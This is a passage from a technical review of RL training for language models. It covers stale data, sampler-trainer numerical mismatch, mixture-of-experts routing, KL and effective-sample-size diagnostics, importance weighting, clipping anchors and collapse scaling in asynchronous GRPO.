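The evidence for taking a token's old probability into account is fairly strong. The binary and atomic estimates both performed better than the ratio alone for all four divergences in the study, on both mathematics and programming.

The ranking of the better rules is less certain. For TV, the atomic and binary estimates differ only by a factor of two, because both limit the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. Yet DPPO scored 2.7 points higher on mathematics and 1.1 points lower on programming. Differences this large can therefore come from a tighter or looser threshold, or from chance.

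The best rule, atomic KL, also allows the fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.80, which it measures as 0.21, just under the threshold of 0.22. DPPO allowed it too at the threshold of 0.2, and GRPO learned faster when Qi and colleagues removed its limits only for rare tokens. These results suggest that the newer rules improve training more by loosening limits on rare tokens than by tightening them on common ones.

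The papers disagree on several points. Qi and colleagues found that the top-K estimate added little overhead and worked as well as the binary one, whereas the October paper reports that it used too much memory and made the threshold hard to tune. The October paper finds KL best overall, but *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* found that ordinary KL and TV penalties did worse than DRPO. DAPO and *BandPO* are meant to let the probabilities of rare tokens rise further, while Qi and colleagues found that letting them fall further did more to speed up early learning.

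Researchers also disagree about whether to limit updates at the level of tokens or whole responses. Li, Liu and colleagues hold that a limit must apply to whole responses, but token-level rules scored highest in the October comparison. That comparison included GSPO among its whole-response methods, but not trust region masking.

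## How training data falls behind the policy, and how the gap is measured

Every limit on update size compares the current policy with an earlier one. The choice of earlier policy is not obvious, even in an online run, where the model generates its own training data. The policy that generated a response is rarely the exact policy being updated, because training takes several steps on each batch, sampling continues while training runs, and the two jobs use different software. In some models, the two programs send the same token through different parts of the network.

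### Several steps on one batch

*PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) defines lag as the number of optimiser steps between the behaviour policy and the current one. If a system splits a batch into 32 minibatches and takes one step on each, the first minibatch has a lag of 0 and the last a lag of 31.

The batches are so large because a graphics processor (GPU) generates text efficiently only when it works on many responses at once. For a 7-billion-parameter model, Piché and colleagues found that throughput rose almost in proportion to the number of simultaneous responses, up to about 128 per GPU. Sampling only enough text for one step would leave a large cluster mostly idle.

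### Weights that change in the middle of a response

Sampling is the slowest part of the training loop, taking up to 83.1% of the total time in reasoning tasks according to *Laminar* (2025). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that some reasoning answers run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens. If training waits for a whole batch, every machine has to wait for the longest answer. Asynchronous systems avoid this by sampling on some GPUs ("actors") and updating the model on others ("learners"), with both running continuously. *Laminar* notes that if sampling is allowed to lag training by only one update, the longest responses can still cause delays.

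New weights then often arrive while a response is half written. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets each actor finish its current minibatch under the old weights. The AReaL system instead interrupts the response and discards the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for the tokens so far. It then recomputes the cache with the new weights and continues writing. PipelineRL also switches weights at once but keeps the old cache, which is faster than recomputing it.

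Suppose a response has 8,000 tokens. The actor generates the first 6,000 with version 20 of the weights, then receives version 22 and generates the last 2,000. The learner is still at version 22 when the response is complete, but the response waits in a queue until the learner uses it at version 25. The first 6,000 tokens are then five versions old and the last 2,000 are three versions old, so the average age per token is 4.5 versions.

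Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, divide this average into two parts. If the actor wrote token $t$ with version $v_t$, the response was complete at version $c$ and training uses it at version $j$, then

$$\text{average lag} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(c-v_t) \;+\; (j-c)$$

The first term is the lag acquired during generation, here 1.5 versions, and the second is the lag acquired while waiting in the queue, here 3. Waiting lag comes from a backlog of finished responses, and a shorter queue removes it. Generation lag grows with response length, so a filter that discards the oldest data would tend to discard answers to harder problems.

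The number of versions a response lags behind is also a poor measure of how much the policy has changed. Piché and colleagues saved a checkpoint after every training step and simulated responses that were each written by up to 32 checkpoints in turn. These mixed responses stayed close to what the newest checkpoint would have written, while responses written entirely by the oldest checkpoint diverged further as the lag grew. Keeping the old cache added only a little divergence. Li, Ling and colleagues therefore use the new weights to rescore text written before a switch, and discount the generation lag if the probabilities have barely changed.

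Just after a switch, the new weights are continuing text that the old weights generated, and the tokens they produce can still be unusual. In training runs for a web-search agent, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios*, found that the probability ratio moved sharply away from 1 at these points and that the model's uncertainty about the next token rose. They interpret the jump as useful exploration, but the measurement alone can't distinguish exploration from harm.

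### Identical weights, different probabilities

Most systems sample with an inference program such as vLLM or SGLang and train with a separate program such as FSDP or Megatron. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* points out that even with identical weights, the two can give significantly different token probabilities, which makes nominally on-policy training off-policy.

Rounding can make two programs give the same text different probabilities. In BF16, a 16-bit number format common in AI, adding 1 to 256 gives 256, because the format can't represent 257. So (256 + 1) + 1 is 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) is 258. Two programs that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore get different results. The order can also depend on how many requests a server is handling, so even one program may give the same text different probabilities at different times.

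Most of these differences are tiny, but some change which token is most likely. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example in which the sampler's most likely continuation of "The problem states" was "that". With the same weights, the training software's most likely continuation was a colon and a line break.

### Mixture-of-experts models

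Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model has many small subnetworks, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and activates only the few with the highest scores. If two experts are nearly tied for the last active slot, a rounding error can change which one is activated, and the output may change substantially.

In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They used SGLang to sample Qwen3-30B-A3B's answers to 2,048 mathematics problems, then passed the same text, about 20 million response tokens, through Megatron. About 10% of routers chose different experts. Since every token passes through dozens of routers, 94% of tokens were sent to different experts in at least one layer. The estimated KL divergence between the two programs was 0.0015 nats per token, compared with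 0.0006 for Qwen3-8B, which has no experts. Tokens whose probability differed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common in Qwen3-30B-A3B as in Qwen3-8B.

To confirm the cause, Ma and colleagues recorded the sampler's choice of experts and made the training software reuse it. The divergence fell to 0.00075, close to that of the model without experts. Storing these choices makes the rollout data much larger. The training framework described in *Miles v0.1* (2026) stores one 32-bit number per active expert, layer and token. For an 8,000-token response from a model with 48 layers and eight active experts, that is about 12 megabytes, compared with 32 kilobytes for the token probabilities.

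Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* that replaying the sampler's routing choices also changes what training optimises, because the gradient is computed for a model with fixed routes rather than one that selects its own. Training updates can also change the routes, so stale data and routing differences are hard to separate in mixture-of-experts models.

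### Two factors in one ratio

The total ratio between the current policy $\pi_\theta$ and the behaviour policy $\mu$ is the product of two ratios, with the proximal policy $\pi_{\text{prox}}$ in between:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)} = \frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{prox}}(a\mid s)} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)}$$

If the proximal policy is the model at the start of the batch, the current/proximal factor measures how much the policy has changed during the steps taken on that batch. The proximal/behaviour factor measures the gap that existed before those steps, including the effects of asynchronous lag, rounding and routing.

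Suppose the behaviour policy sampled a token with probability 0.30. Updates on other data then lowered the token's probability to 0.20 before training reached the response, and steps on the current batch raised it back to 0.30.

| Behaviour | Proximal | Current | Current/proximal | Proximal/behaviour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

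In the first row, the total of 1 is the correct importance weight for this token. But logging only the total would hide the fact that the latest steps raised the token's probability by half, a ratio of 1.5, which is well above PPO's usual limit of 1.2. In the second row, the current/proximal ratio shows no change, although the token is now twice as likely as when the model sampled it.

*Training–Inference Mismatch and Asynchronous Frameworks* applies the same division to TRPO's improvement bound. The total variation (TV) distance between the behaviour and current policies is at most the distance from the behaviour policy to the proximal policy plus the distance from the proximal policy to the current policy. The guarantee weakens as either distance grows, and clipping against the proximal policy limits only the second.

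Zheng and colleagues also divide the proximal/behaviour factor into numerical mismatch and staleness. They score the response with the training software at the sampler's own weights, so any difference from the sampler's score comes from software alone. The two parts add up in logarithms, and *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* uses this to track them over 40 training steps. A sampler with weights compressed to 8 bits had a numerical mismatch of about 0.02 nats per token throughout. For a 16-bit sampler that kept its initial weights, the numerical mismatch stayed below 0.001 nats, while staleness grew by two orders of magnitude.

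This division requires an extra pass through the model with the old weights. The 8,000-token response above would need copies of versions 20 and 22. If the sampler had also kept its old cache, neither copy could exactly reproduce the probabilities of the last 2,000 tokens.

### What to record

The sampler has to save each token's log probability and policy version during generation, since the training software may be unable to reconstruct them later. The saved log probability must come from the distribution the token was drawn from. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* warns that many samplers exclude unlikely tokens before drawing one, but can report probabilities calculated before the exclusion. Systems should also pass on token IDs instead of text, because retokenising the text can give a different sequence.

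The training software adds the probabilities under the proximal and current policies, and calculates summary figures from them:

| Quantity | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Lag in versions | Delay during generation and waiting | How much the policy changed per version |
| Clip fraction | Share of tokens whose gradient clipping removed | Any gap outside the clipped ratio |
| KL divergence | Average gap between two policies | A few extreme tokens |
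| Ratio tails | The largest ratios, and how many exceed a threshold | Small errors in a consistent direction |
| Effective sample size | How evenly importance weights are spread | An error that affects all weights equally |

The term "clipped fraction" can refer to different quantities. In *Training-Inference-Mismatch*, from the documentation for the Swift training framework, it is the share of samples whose importance weight was capped or set to zero, which is a separate mechanism from PPO's clipping.

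### Three ways to estimate KL from samples

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three estimators that need only the probability of the sampled token. For samples from a policy $q$ and a ratio $r = p/q$, each has an average that equals or approximates $D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$:

$$k_1 = -\log r \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log r)^2 \qquad k_3 = r - 1 - \log r$$

The first estimator is the definition of KL applied to a single sample. It is unbiased, but it is often negative and varies widely. The second is never negative, but it is biased. The third adds $r-1$ to the first. It is still unbiased because $r-1$ averages to zero under $q$, and it is never negative.

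Schulman tested the KL estimators on pairs of normal distributions. The last column of the table below shows their results for the rare token from the discussion of clipping, whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 while the probabilities of all other tokens fall in proportion. The spread is the standard deviation of a one-sample estimate divided by the true KL.

| Estimator | Bell curves, KL 0.005 | Bell curves, KL 0.5 | Rare token, KL 0.0095 |
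|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | No bias, spread 20 | No bias, spread 2 | No bias, spread 4.9 |
| $k_2$ | Bias +0.2%, spread 1.42 | Bias +25%, spread 1.73 | Bias −88%, spread 11 |
| $k_3$ | No bias, spread 1.42 | No bias, spread 1.7 | No bias, spread 99 |

For the two close bell curves, estimating the KL to within about 10% takes about 200 samples with $k_3$ and 40,000 with $k_1$. For the rare token, $k_1$ is the better estimator. One draw in 10,000 gives a $k_3$ of 94, and every other draw gives about 0.00005. A batch of 1,000 draws would probably miss the rare token, and the $k_3$ estimate would then be about 1/190 of the true divergence.

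Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, show that the variance of $k_3$ is not always lower than that of $k_1$ and can be unbounded. Their estimator also samples responses, but it calculates the exact KL between the two policies' next-token distributions at each position and adds up the results. The estimator is unbiased, and its variance is never higher than that of $k_1$. However, it needs both policies' probabilities for the whole vocabulary, and samplers usually return probabilities for only a few tokens.

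All three formulas also assume that the tokens were sampled from $q$. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that the average of $k_3$ does not estimate either KL divergence if the tokens come from any other source. This matters in asynchronous training, where the current and proximal policies are compared on tokens that an older policy generated.

### Effective sample size

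If a few samples have much larger importance weights than the rest, they dominate the average and the others hardly count. The effective sample size measures this as a share of the $N$ samples:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{N\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If a batch has eight samples, seven with a weight of 1 and one with a weight of 5, the weights sum to 12 and their squares sum to 32. The effective sample size, as a fraction of the batch, is 12²/(8 × 32), or 0.56, which is equivalent to about 4.5 equally weighted samples. If the largest weight is 9 instead, the fraction falls to 0.36, or 2.9 samples. If all eight weights are 0.5, the fraction is exactly 1, even though every weight is half what it would be for on-policy data. Swift therefore also logs the average weight, which should be close to 1.

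Training data can include very old tokens and still have a relatively high effective sample size. In the training runs of Piché and colleagues, some tokens in PipelineRL were more than 50,000 samples old, or about 49 updates, which was older than any in the conventional runs they compared it with. Yet PipelineRL's effective sample size was about the same as that of a conventional run with eight steps per batch, and higher than that of one with 32.

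The effective sample size can also give an early warning. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, a 1.7-billion-parameter model was trained with importance weights on data from a sampler whose weights were never updated. The effective sample size fell below one half at step 11, when the average lag was only 0.15 nats per token. From that step on, the model differed from an on-policy run by more than independent on-policy runs differed from each other. The threshold of one half comes from short runs on one arithmetic task, so other tasks may need a different one.

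### Removing the numerical mismatch

Numerical mismatch usually occurs alongside lag, clipping and poorly chosen settings, so it is hard to tell whether the mismatch caused a collapse. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* removes the mismatch with a sampler called VeXact, whose token probabilities match those of the training software to the last bit. VeXact uses the same model code as the training software and fixes the order of every addition, whatever the batch size. The paper compares runs that use VeXact with runs that use vLLM.

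In the first comparison they took a single policy-gradient step per batch, with no clipping. The data had no lag, so the numerical mismatch was the only difference between the runs. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the vLLM run improved at first and began to deteriorate after step 280:

| Sampler | Training reward | Score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, at step 280 | 0.574 | 0.293 |
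| vLLM, after the decline | 0.255 | 0.067 |
| VeXact | 0.753 | 0.534 |

The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which has no experts, was also unstable with vLLM and much more stable with VeXact, so routing differences can't be the whole explanation.

The second comparison used GRPO with four steps per batch on the smaller model. With VeXact, the training reward stayed at about 0.93. The two vLLM versions differed in the denominator of the clipped ratio. In the first, the training software recalculated the old probabilities, so the ratio left out the numerical mismatch. The reward fell from 0.87 to 0.40 in the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to almost zero after step 1,665. In the second, the ratio used the sampler's own probabilities, and the reward fell to about 0.4 and stayed there.

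The second version's failure is harder to explain because its denominator was correct. The researchers argue that an update improves the policy computed by the training software, but that some of the improvement is lost when the sampler runs the same weights. In a small test, 17.3% of token probabilities moved against the sign of their advantage with vLLM, and none did with VeXact. The VeXact result is surprising because all tokens share the same parameters, so an update would normally move some probabilities the wrong way.

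These experiments are strong evidence that numerical mismatch alone can cause training to collapse. The GRPO result held with three random seeds, a second dataset and a Llama model, though all the tasks were mathematical. The mismatch does not always lead to collapse, since many systems train successfully with ordinary samplers.

### Averages that look safe

In the run with recalculated probabilities, both $k_1$ and $k_3$ stayed almost flat for the first 700 steps, although the reward was already falling. Both measured the difference between the current policy and the training software's version of the old one, so they left out the mismatch that was causing the damage. Positive and negative values of $k_1$ also cancelled out. The mismatch shifted the tokens' contributions to the objective, more so for tokens with negative advantages. Even small errors can accumulate over hundreds of updates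 if they consistently favour one direction.

Averages can also hide extreme tokens. The average gap between the two programs' log probabilities was small in every batch, but the largest gaps were close to 1, a probability ratio of about 2.7. Zhao and colleagues point out that such gaps tend to occur at low-probability tokens, where a tiny rounding difference changes the ratio a great deal. The most extreme ratios can therefore come from positions where the model is almost certain of the next token but the sampler picks a different one.

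Lag can also be concentrated in a few tokens. In one of the runs with a sampler that never received new weights, 1% of tokens accounted for 78% of the total lag at step 5, but only 11% by step 40. Effective sample size does not reliably detect a single outlier either. If all other weights are 1, a single weight of 5 lowers it to 0.56 of the sample count among eight samples, but only to 0.98 among 1,000.

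## Correcting for old data, and how much delay training tolerates

If the sampler saves the probability of each token it draws, training can use importance sampling to correct for the difference between the behaviour policy and the current one. The exact correction is too noisy for long responses, so practical systems use approximations and limit how old the data can be.

### Weighting tokens or whole responses

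The exact correction weights each response by its probability under the current policy $\pi_\theta$ divided by its probability under the behaviour policy $\mu$, which is the product of its token ratios:

$$W = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Averages with these weights are unbiased if the behaviour policy could have produced everything the current policy can, but their variance grows quickly with length. Suppose the token ratios vary independently around 1 with a variance of 0.001, or a KL divergence of about 0.0005 nats per token. The average of $W^2$ is then $1.001^T$. At 1,000 tokens this is 2.7, and the effective sample size is 37% of the batch. At 10,000 tokens it is about 22,000, so 22,000 responses carry about as much information as one response sampled from the current policy. Ma and colleagues measured a slightly larger divergence, 0.0006 nats per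 token, between two programs running identical Qwen3-8B weights. Numerical mismatch alone can therefore make whole-response weights useless for long reasoning.

Most systems instead weight each token by its own ratio. These weights stay moderate however long the response is, but they don't account for changes in the probabilities of the other tokens. The earlier two-token policy shows the bias. Its first token is X or Y, its second is B or C, and the reward is 1 for XB, 4 for YC and 0 otherwise. In the old data, B appears half the time, so responses that start with Y earn 2 on average and those that start with X earn 0.5.

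Suppose training has since raised B's probability to 0.9. The expected reward is now 0.4 for responses starting with Y and 0.9 for those starting with X. Token weighting still uses the old averages, 2 for Y and 0.5 for X, so it continues to make Y more likely. Whole-response weights correct this by multiplying the reward of each YC response by 0.2 and that of each XB response by 1.8, which gives the right averages of 0.4 and 0.9.

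The bias does not always change where training ends up. Bai, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization*, add a penalty to the token-weighted update. For each token, the penalty sums the log ratios of that token and all later ones, relative to a recent proximal policy. They prove that the expected update is then zero only at the policy that best balances reward against KL divergence from the proximal policy, even if the data came from a mixture of older policies. The proof assumes that those older policies cover all the relevant responses and that the model is expressive enough. Before training reaches the optimal policy, the update can still differ from the true gradient.

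The practical method, Proximal KL, departs from the theorem by bounding each log ratio and summing only over a limited window of tokens. With Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, it beat GRPO in all seven off-policy comparisons, by up to 2.58 percentage points averaged over eight mathematics benchmarks. Proximal KL also did better with token weights than with whole-response weights or no weights.

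### Capping or discarding large weights

Even a single token can have an extreme weight. Truncated importance sampling replaces every weight above a cap with the cap, while masking sets those weights to zero. In a batch with seven weights of 1 and one of 9, the effective sample size is 0.36 of the batch size. A cap of 2 raises it to 0.92, and masking the large weight raises it to 0.88.

Capping and masking lower the variance but introduce bias. The token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 makes up 1% of the current policy's samples in that state, but with a cap of 5 the weighted data represent it as only 0.05%. Masking removes it entirely. Both methods under-represent the tokens whose probability has grown by the largest factor since sampling, including any that the policy now produces too often.

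In Qi and colleagues' stability test, CISPO's cap made training collapse sooner. The same happened when they capped the weights at 3 in MiniRL, a clipped algorithm from Zheng and colleagues at Qwen. However, the experiment used one small model and one set of problems, and many large systems train successfully with caps.

### Clipping around a newer policy

Stale data create a further problem for PPO, because its clipped ratio compares the current policy with the one that produced the data. If that policy is several versions old, many ratios are already outside the clipping interval before training takes its first step on the batch. Decoupled PPO, which Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman introduced in 2021, gives the two uses of the ratio separate denominators:

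$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\mu}\,\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\;\text{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{prox}}}$$

The factor in front corrects for the data having been sampled from the behaviour policy, and clipping limits only movement away from the proximal policy $\pi_{\text{prox}}$. Hilton and colleagues used a moving average of recent weights as the proximal policy so that runs with different batch sizes would behave alike. Asynchronous language-model systems usually use the trainer's weights at the start of the current update instead.

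The table below applies both rules to the two tokens from the earlier example of splitting the probability ratio, now with a positive advantage and the usual interval of 0.8 to 1.2.

| Behaviour | Proximal | Current | Ordinary clipping | Decoupled clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Ratio 2.0, no gradient | Ratio 1.0, gradient with a weight of 2.0 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | Ratio 1.0, gradient with a weight of 1.0 | Ratio 1.5, no gradient |

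Ordinary clipping blocks the first token because of earlier updates, and misses the change that the current batch made to the second.

Decoupling also removes a safeguard against drift from the sampler's policy. Ordinary clipping stops rewarding increases in a token's probability once it reaches 1.2 times its value under the sampler's policy, however many batches have passed. Decoupled clipping measures the increase from the proximal policy instead, so the limit resets each time that policy is replaced. Five batches can therefore raise the ratio to $1.2^5$, or about 2.5, while the sampler still runs the same weights.

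### Why the newer anchor failed in one test and worked in others

Qi and colleagues tested this choice with DPPO, their divergence-based method, which had trained stably with its limit anchored to the behaviour policy. When they changed only the anchor, using the old policy as recalculated by the training software, the gap between the two programs grew and the reward collapsed. MiniRL, which clips around the same recalculated policy, also collapsed, as did a run with the narrow mask that had prevented collapse when anchored to the behaviour policy. Qi and colleagues conclude that the limit must apply to the distance from the behaviour policy, and note that skipping the recalculation reduces the computation needed for training by about 25%.

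*AsyncWebRL* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite. An 8-billion-parameter vision-language model was trained to carry out tasks on websites while sampling and training ran at the same time. At the start of training, ordinary clipping removed gradients about twice as often as decoupled clipping, and the training reward rose much more slowly. In tests of AReaL, an asynchronous system for reasoning models, ordinary clipping also reduced accuracy on mathematics when the data were several versions old, and decoupling recovered most of the loss.

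The gap between the two anchors had a different cause in each experiment. Qi and colleagues gave the sampler the latest weights for each new batch, so the behaviour policy and its recalculated version had identical weights and differed only through numerical mismatch. Anchoring the limit to the recalculated version left this mismatch out, so nothing discouraged updates that made it worse. In AsyncWebRL, the sampler was about 1.5 versions behind on average, and much of the gap was recent learning, which ordinary clipping treated as excessive change.

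The outcomes are also not quite comparable. Qi and colleagues trained until the stable methods were close to perfect accuracy. The AsyncWebRL comparison used one random seed and measured how quickly the reward rose, not whether either version would eventually collapse.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, provide a useful third case. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 400 updates on a fixed pool of responses, which the initial model had written. One version of GRPO clipped around the policy that wrote the pool. Another clipped around a copy of the trained model, refreshed every eight updates, and capped the remaining importance weight at 2. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, averaged over three seeds, was:

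| Updates | Clipping around the behaviour policy | Clipping around a newer policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.0% | 33.0% |
| 80 | 37.6% | 54.6% |
| 240 | 38.9% | 58.3% |
| 400 | 39.6% | 42.7% |

Clipping around the behaviour policy kept the model so close to its data that it learned little. The newer anchor let the model learn far more, but the model then lost most of the gain as it drifted from that data. The comparison changes both the cap and the anchor, so it does not isolate the effect of either.

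The newer anchor therefore seems reasonable when fresh data arrive often, because each refresh of the sampler removes the accumulated lag. It is risky when the data stay fixed, or when software causes a gap that refreshing the weights cannot remove. Systems that use it also cap the lag directly. According to Bai and colleagues, AReaL allows a lag of four versions for coding and eight for mathematics, while AsyncWebRL allows two. The behaviour anchor also does not fix numerical mismatch, since GRPO broke down with either denominator in the earlier comparison with the VeXact sampler.

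### Early tests of old data

In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured how old data affects training on the original RLHF task of summarising posts. The model generated enough responses for $N$ minibatches, then took one update on each before sampling again. As $N$ grew, PPO's summaries won fewer comparisons. Online DPO, which trains on pairs of sampled responses ranked by the reward model, tolerated old data best. Larger policies tolerated it better than smaller ones, but a larger reward model did not help.

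They then trained a chatbot from Llama 3.1 8B, generating each batch while training on the previous one. This took about 40% less time than alternating the two jobs and produced an equally good chatbot. These experiments are still valuable because they used a learned reward, whereas most later studies of stale data use mathematics problems whose answers a program can check.

*BAPO* (2025) found that using older data with GRPO led to more clipping, less stable training and a faster fall in entropy, which measures how varied the model's choices are. Clipping more tokens wastes useful data, but when Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2025) removed clipping in *Prosperity before Collapse*, the model improved quickly at first and then training collapsed.

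M2PO is designed to keep the early gains. It limits the average squared log ratio over a batch by masking the most extreme tokens, and only as many as necessary to get below the limit. On very stale data, the share of tokens losing their gradient fell from 1.22% to 0.06%. Across six models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, training remained stable with data at least 256 updates old and performed as well as on-policy training.

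Only a few updates seem to cause training to collapse. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* traces collapse to tokens with negative advantages whose probability has already fallen far below its value under the behaviour policy. The destabilising updates came from the part of the response after such a token. The narrow mask of Qi and colleagues also targeted penalised tokens that had already become much less likely. The continuation of a response is plausibly a poor guide to what the model should learn once the current policy would almost never write the earlier part.

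### Delay multiplied by the learning rate

How much a delay of 32 updates matters depends on how large the updates are. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied delay and update size separately. They trained Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems, using ordinary GRPO with no special correction for stale data. The sampler received new weights every $S$ updates, so the lag rose from 0 to $S-1$ and then returned to 0. The learning rate $\eta$ stayed constant throughout each run.

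Both models gave the same results. The numbers below are the updates completed when the collapse became visible.

| Learning rate | New weights every 8 updates | Every 16 | Every 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| $5\times10^{-7}$ | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| $2\times10^{-7}$ | Stable | 160 | 160 |
| $10^{-7}$ | Stable | Stable | 320 |

The runs remained stable when $S\eta$ was at most $1.6\times10^{-6}$ and collapsed when it was $3.2\times10^{-6}$ or more. Further runs with the 3-billion-parameter model narrowed the range. With an interval of 32 and a learning rate of $8\times10^{-8}$ ($S\eta = 2.56\times10^{-6}$), the model trained for about 1,400 updates without collapsing. Because the limit is on the product of the interval and the learning rate, doubling the interval roughly halves the highest safe learning rate.

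In unstable runs, the time to collapse, measured in updates, depended only on the learning rate $\eta$ and equalled $3.2\times10^{-5}/\eta$. A lower learning rate can therefore hide instability without removing it. At an interval of 32, reducing the rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ delays the collapse from update 32 to update 320, so an experiment that ends at update 300 would look successful.

Song and colleagues explain the two patterns with a feedback model:

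1. Stale data bias each update, and the bias is at most proportional to the lag times the learning rate.
2. If the bias points in the direction in which the policy has recently moved, it reinforces that movement. Above a threshold, the drift sustains itself even when the sampler gets new weights.
3. The optimiser, AdamW, rescales gradients, so a steady drift covers roughly the same distance per unit of learning rate. The policy therefore leaves the region where the surrogate objective is reliable after a fixed total of $\eta$ times the number of updates.

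The first step is a bound proved under local smoothness assumptions. The other two depend on conditions that the experiments did not measure directly, such as whether the bias points in the direction of the recent movement.

The collapse times are also approximate, because Song and colleagues could detect a collapse only in a policy that the sampler had received. Every recorded time is therefore a multiple of the interval. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and an interval of 32, the first new policy the sampler received had already collapsed, so the collapse could have happened at any point in the first 32 updates. Together, the Llama runs are compatible with any constant from $2.88\times10^{-5}$ to $3.20\times10^{-5}$.

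Only the 3-billion-parameter model at an interval of 32 was run with more than one random seed, and all three of its runs collapsed at the same recorded times. Qwen3-8B at an interval of 16 followed the same pattern over time but took twice as long to collapse at each learning rate. The constants are therefore specific to a model and its training setup. "Stable" means only that no collapse occurred before the run ended.

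Song and colleagues also checked whether the similarity between successive gradients could warn of a collapse. Near the stability boundary, the similarity first fell to the level of a stable run and rose again only just before the collapse, so low similarity does not prove that a run is safe.

### A GRPO run that the collapse law would rule out

Zhang and Zhang's experiments with regular sampling give a very different picture. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 8,000 updates at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and changed only the number of minibatches between refreshes of the sampler. GRPO's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was:

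| Minibatches between refreshes | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 42.6% | 42.4% | 42.3% | 42.2% | 39.0% |

At 64 minibatches, the interval times the learning rate is $6.4\times10^{-5}$, 20 times the value at which the Llama runs collapsed. Even at 128 minibatches, accuracy fell by less than four points. The Llama timing law predicts a collapse after 32 updates. The results for 8 and 128 minibatches are averages over three seeds, so the disagreement is unlikely to be due to chance.

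Several settings differed:

| Setting | Song and colleagues, Llama runs | Zhang and Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama 3.2 Instruct, 1B and 3B | Qwen3-1.7B-Base |
| Responses per update | 2,048 | 256 |
| Longest response | 4,096 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
| Weight of the KL penalty towards the starting model | 0.001 | 0.01 |

The choice of model family can't account for the whole difference, because Qwen3-8B also collapsed in the experiments of Song and colleagues. Smaller batches might help, since noisier gradients make a steady drift harder to sustain. In their feedback model the threshold is proportional to the noise, so a batch one-eighth the size, with about 2.8 times as much noise, would raise the threshold by the same factor, far short of 20. The runs that didn't collapse also had a KL penalty ten times stronger and responses at most half as long, but no one has tested how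 much either contributes. Zhang and Zhang also discarded prompts on which all eight answers received the same score.

Clipping may be the most important difference. Zhang and Zhang used the sampler's recorded probabilities as the denominator of the clipped ratio, so clipping accounted for the full lag. GRPO's divergence from the behaviour policy hardly changed between 8 and 128 minibatches. On the fixed pool of responses, 400 updates improved the model only slightly. In the Llama runs at the same learning rate and an interval of 32, fewer than 33 updates on data from the unchanged initial policy ruined the model. The same kind of clipping should have made such a fast collapse much less likely.

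Song and colleagues also put the behaviour policy in the denominator in their equations, but their list of settings does not include which probabilities the software used. If it recalculated them with the current weights before each update, every ratio would have been 1, because training took only one step per batch. Clipping would then have had no effect, and nothing would have corrected for the lag. Repeating a few of the Llama runs with the sampler's recorded probabilities would test this conjecture.

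Strong clipping also limits how much the model can learn before it needs new data. With 128 minibatches between refreshes, 8,000 updates include only about 62 refreshes, which may be why accuracy finally fell. In the same comparison, the version with a newer anchor and capped weights reached 40.7% instead of 39.0%. Zhang and Zhang's own method scored 46.4% at this delay, almost the same as at 8 minibatches. It compares responses to the same prompt after subtracting a penalty for moving away from a regularly refreshed reference policy, and it uses no importance weights. How much delay training tolerates therefore depends heavily on the objective, and a maximum lag found for one algorithm may not apply to another.

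### Preventing the gap

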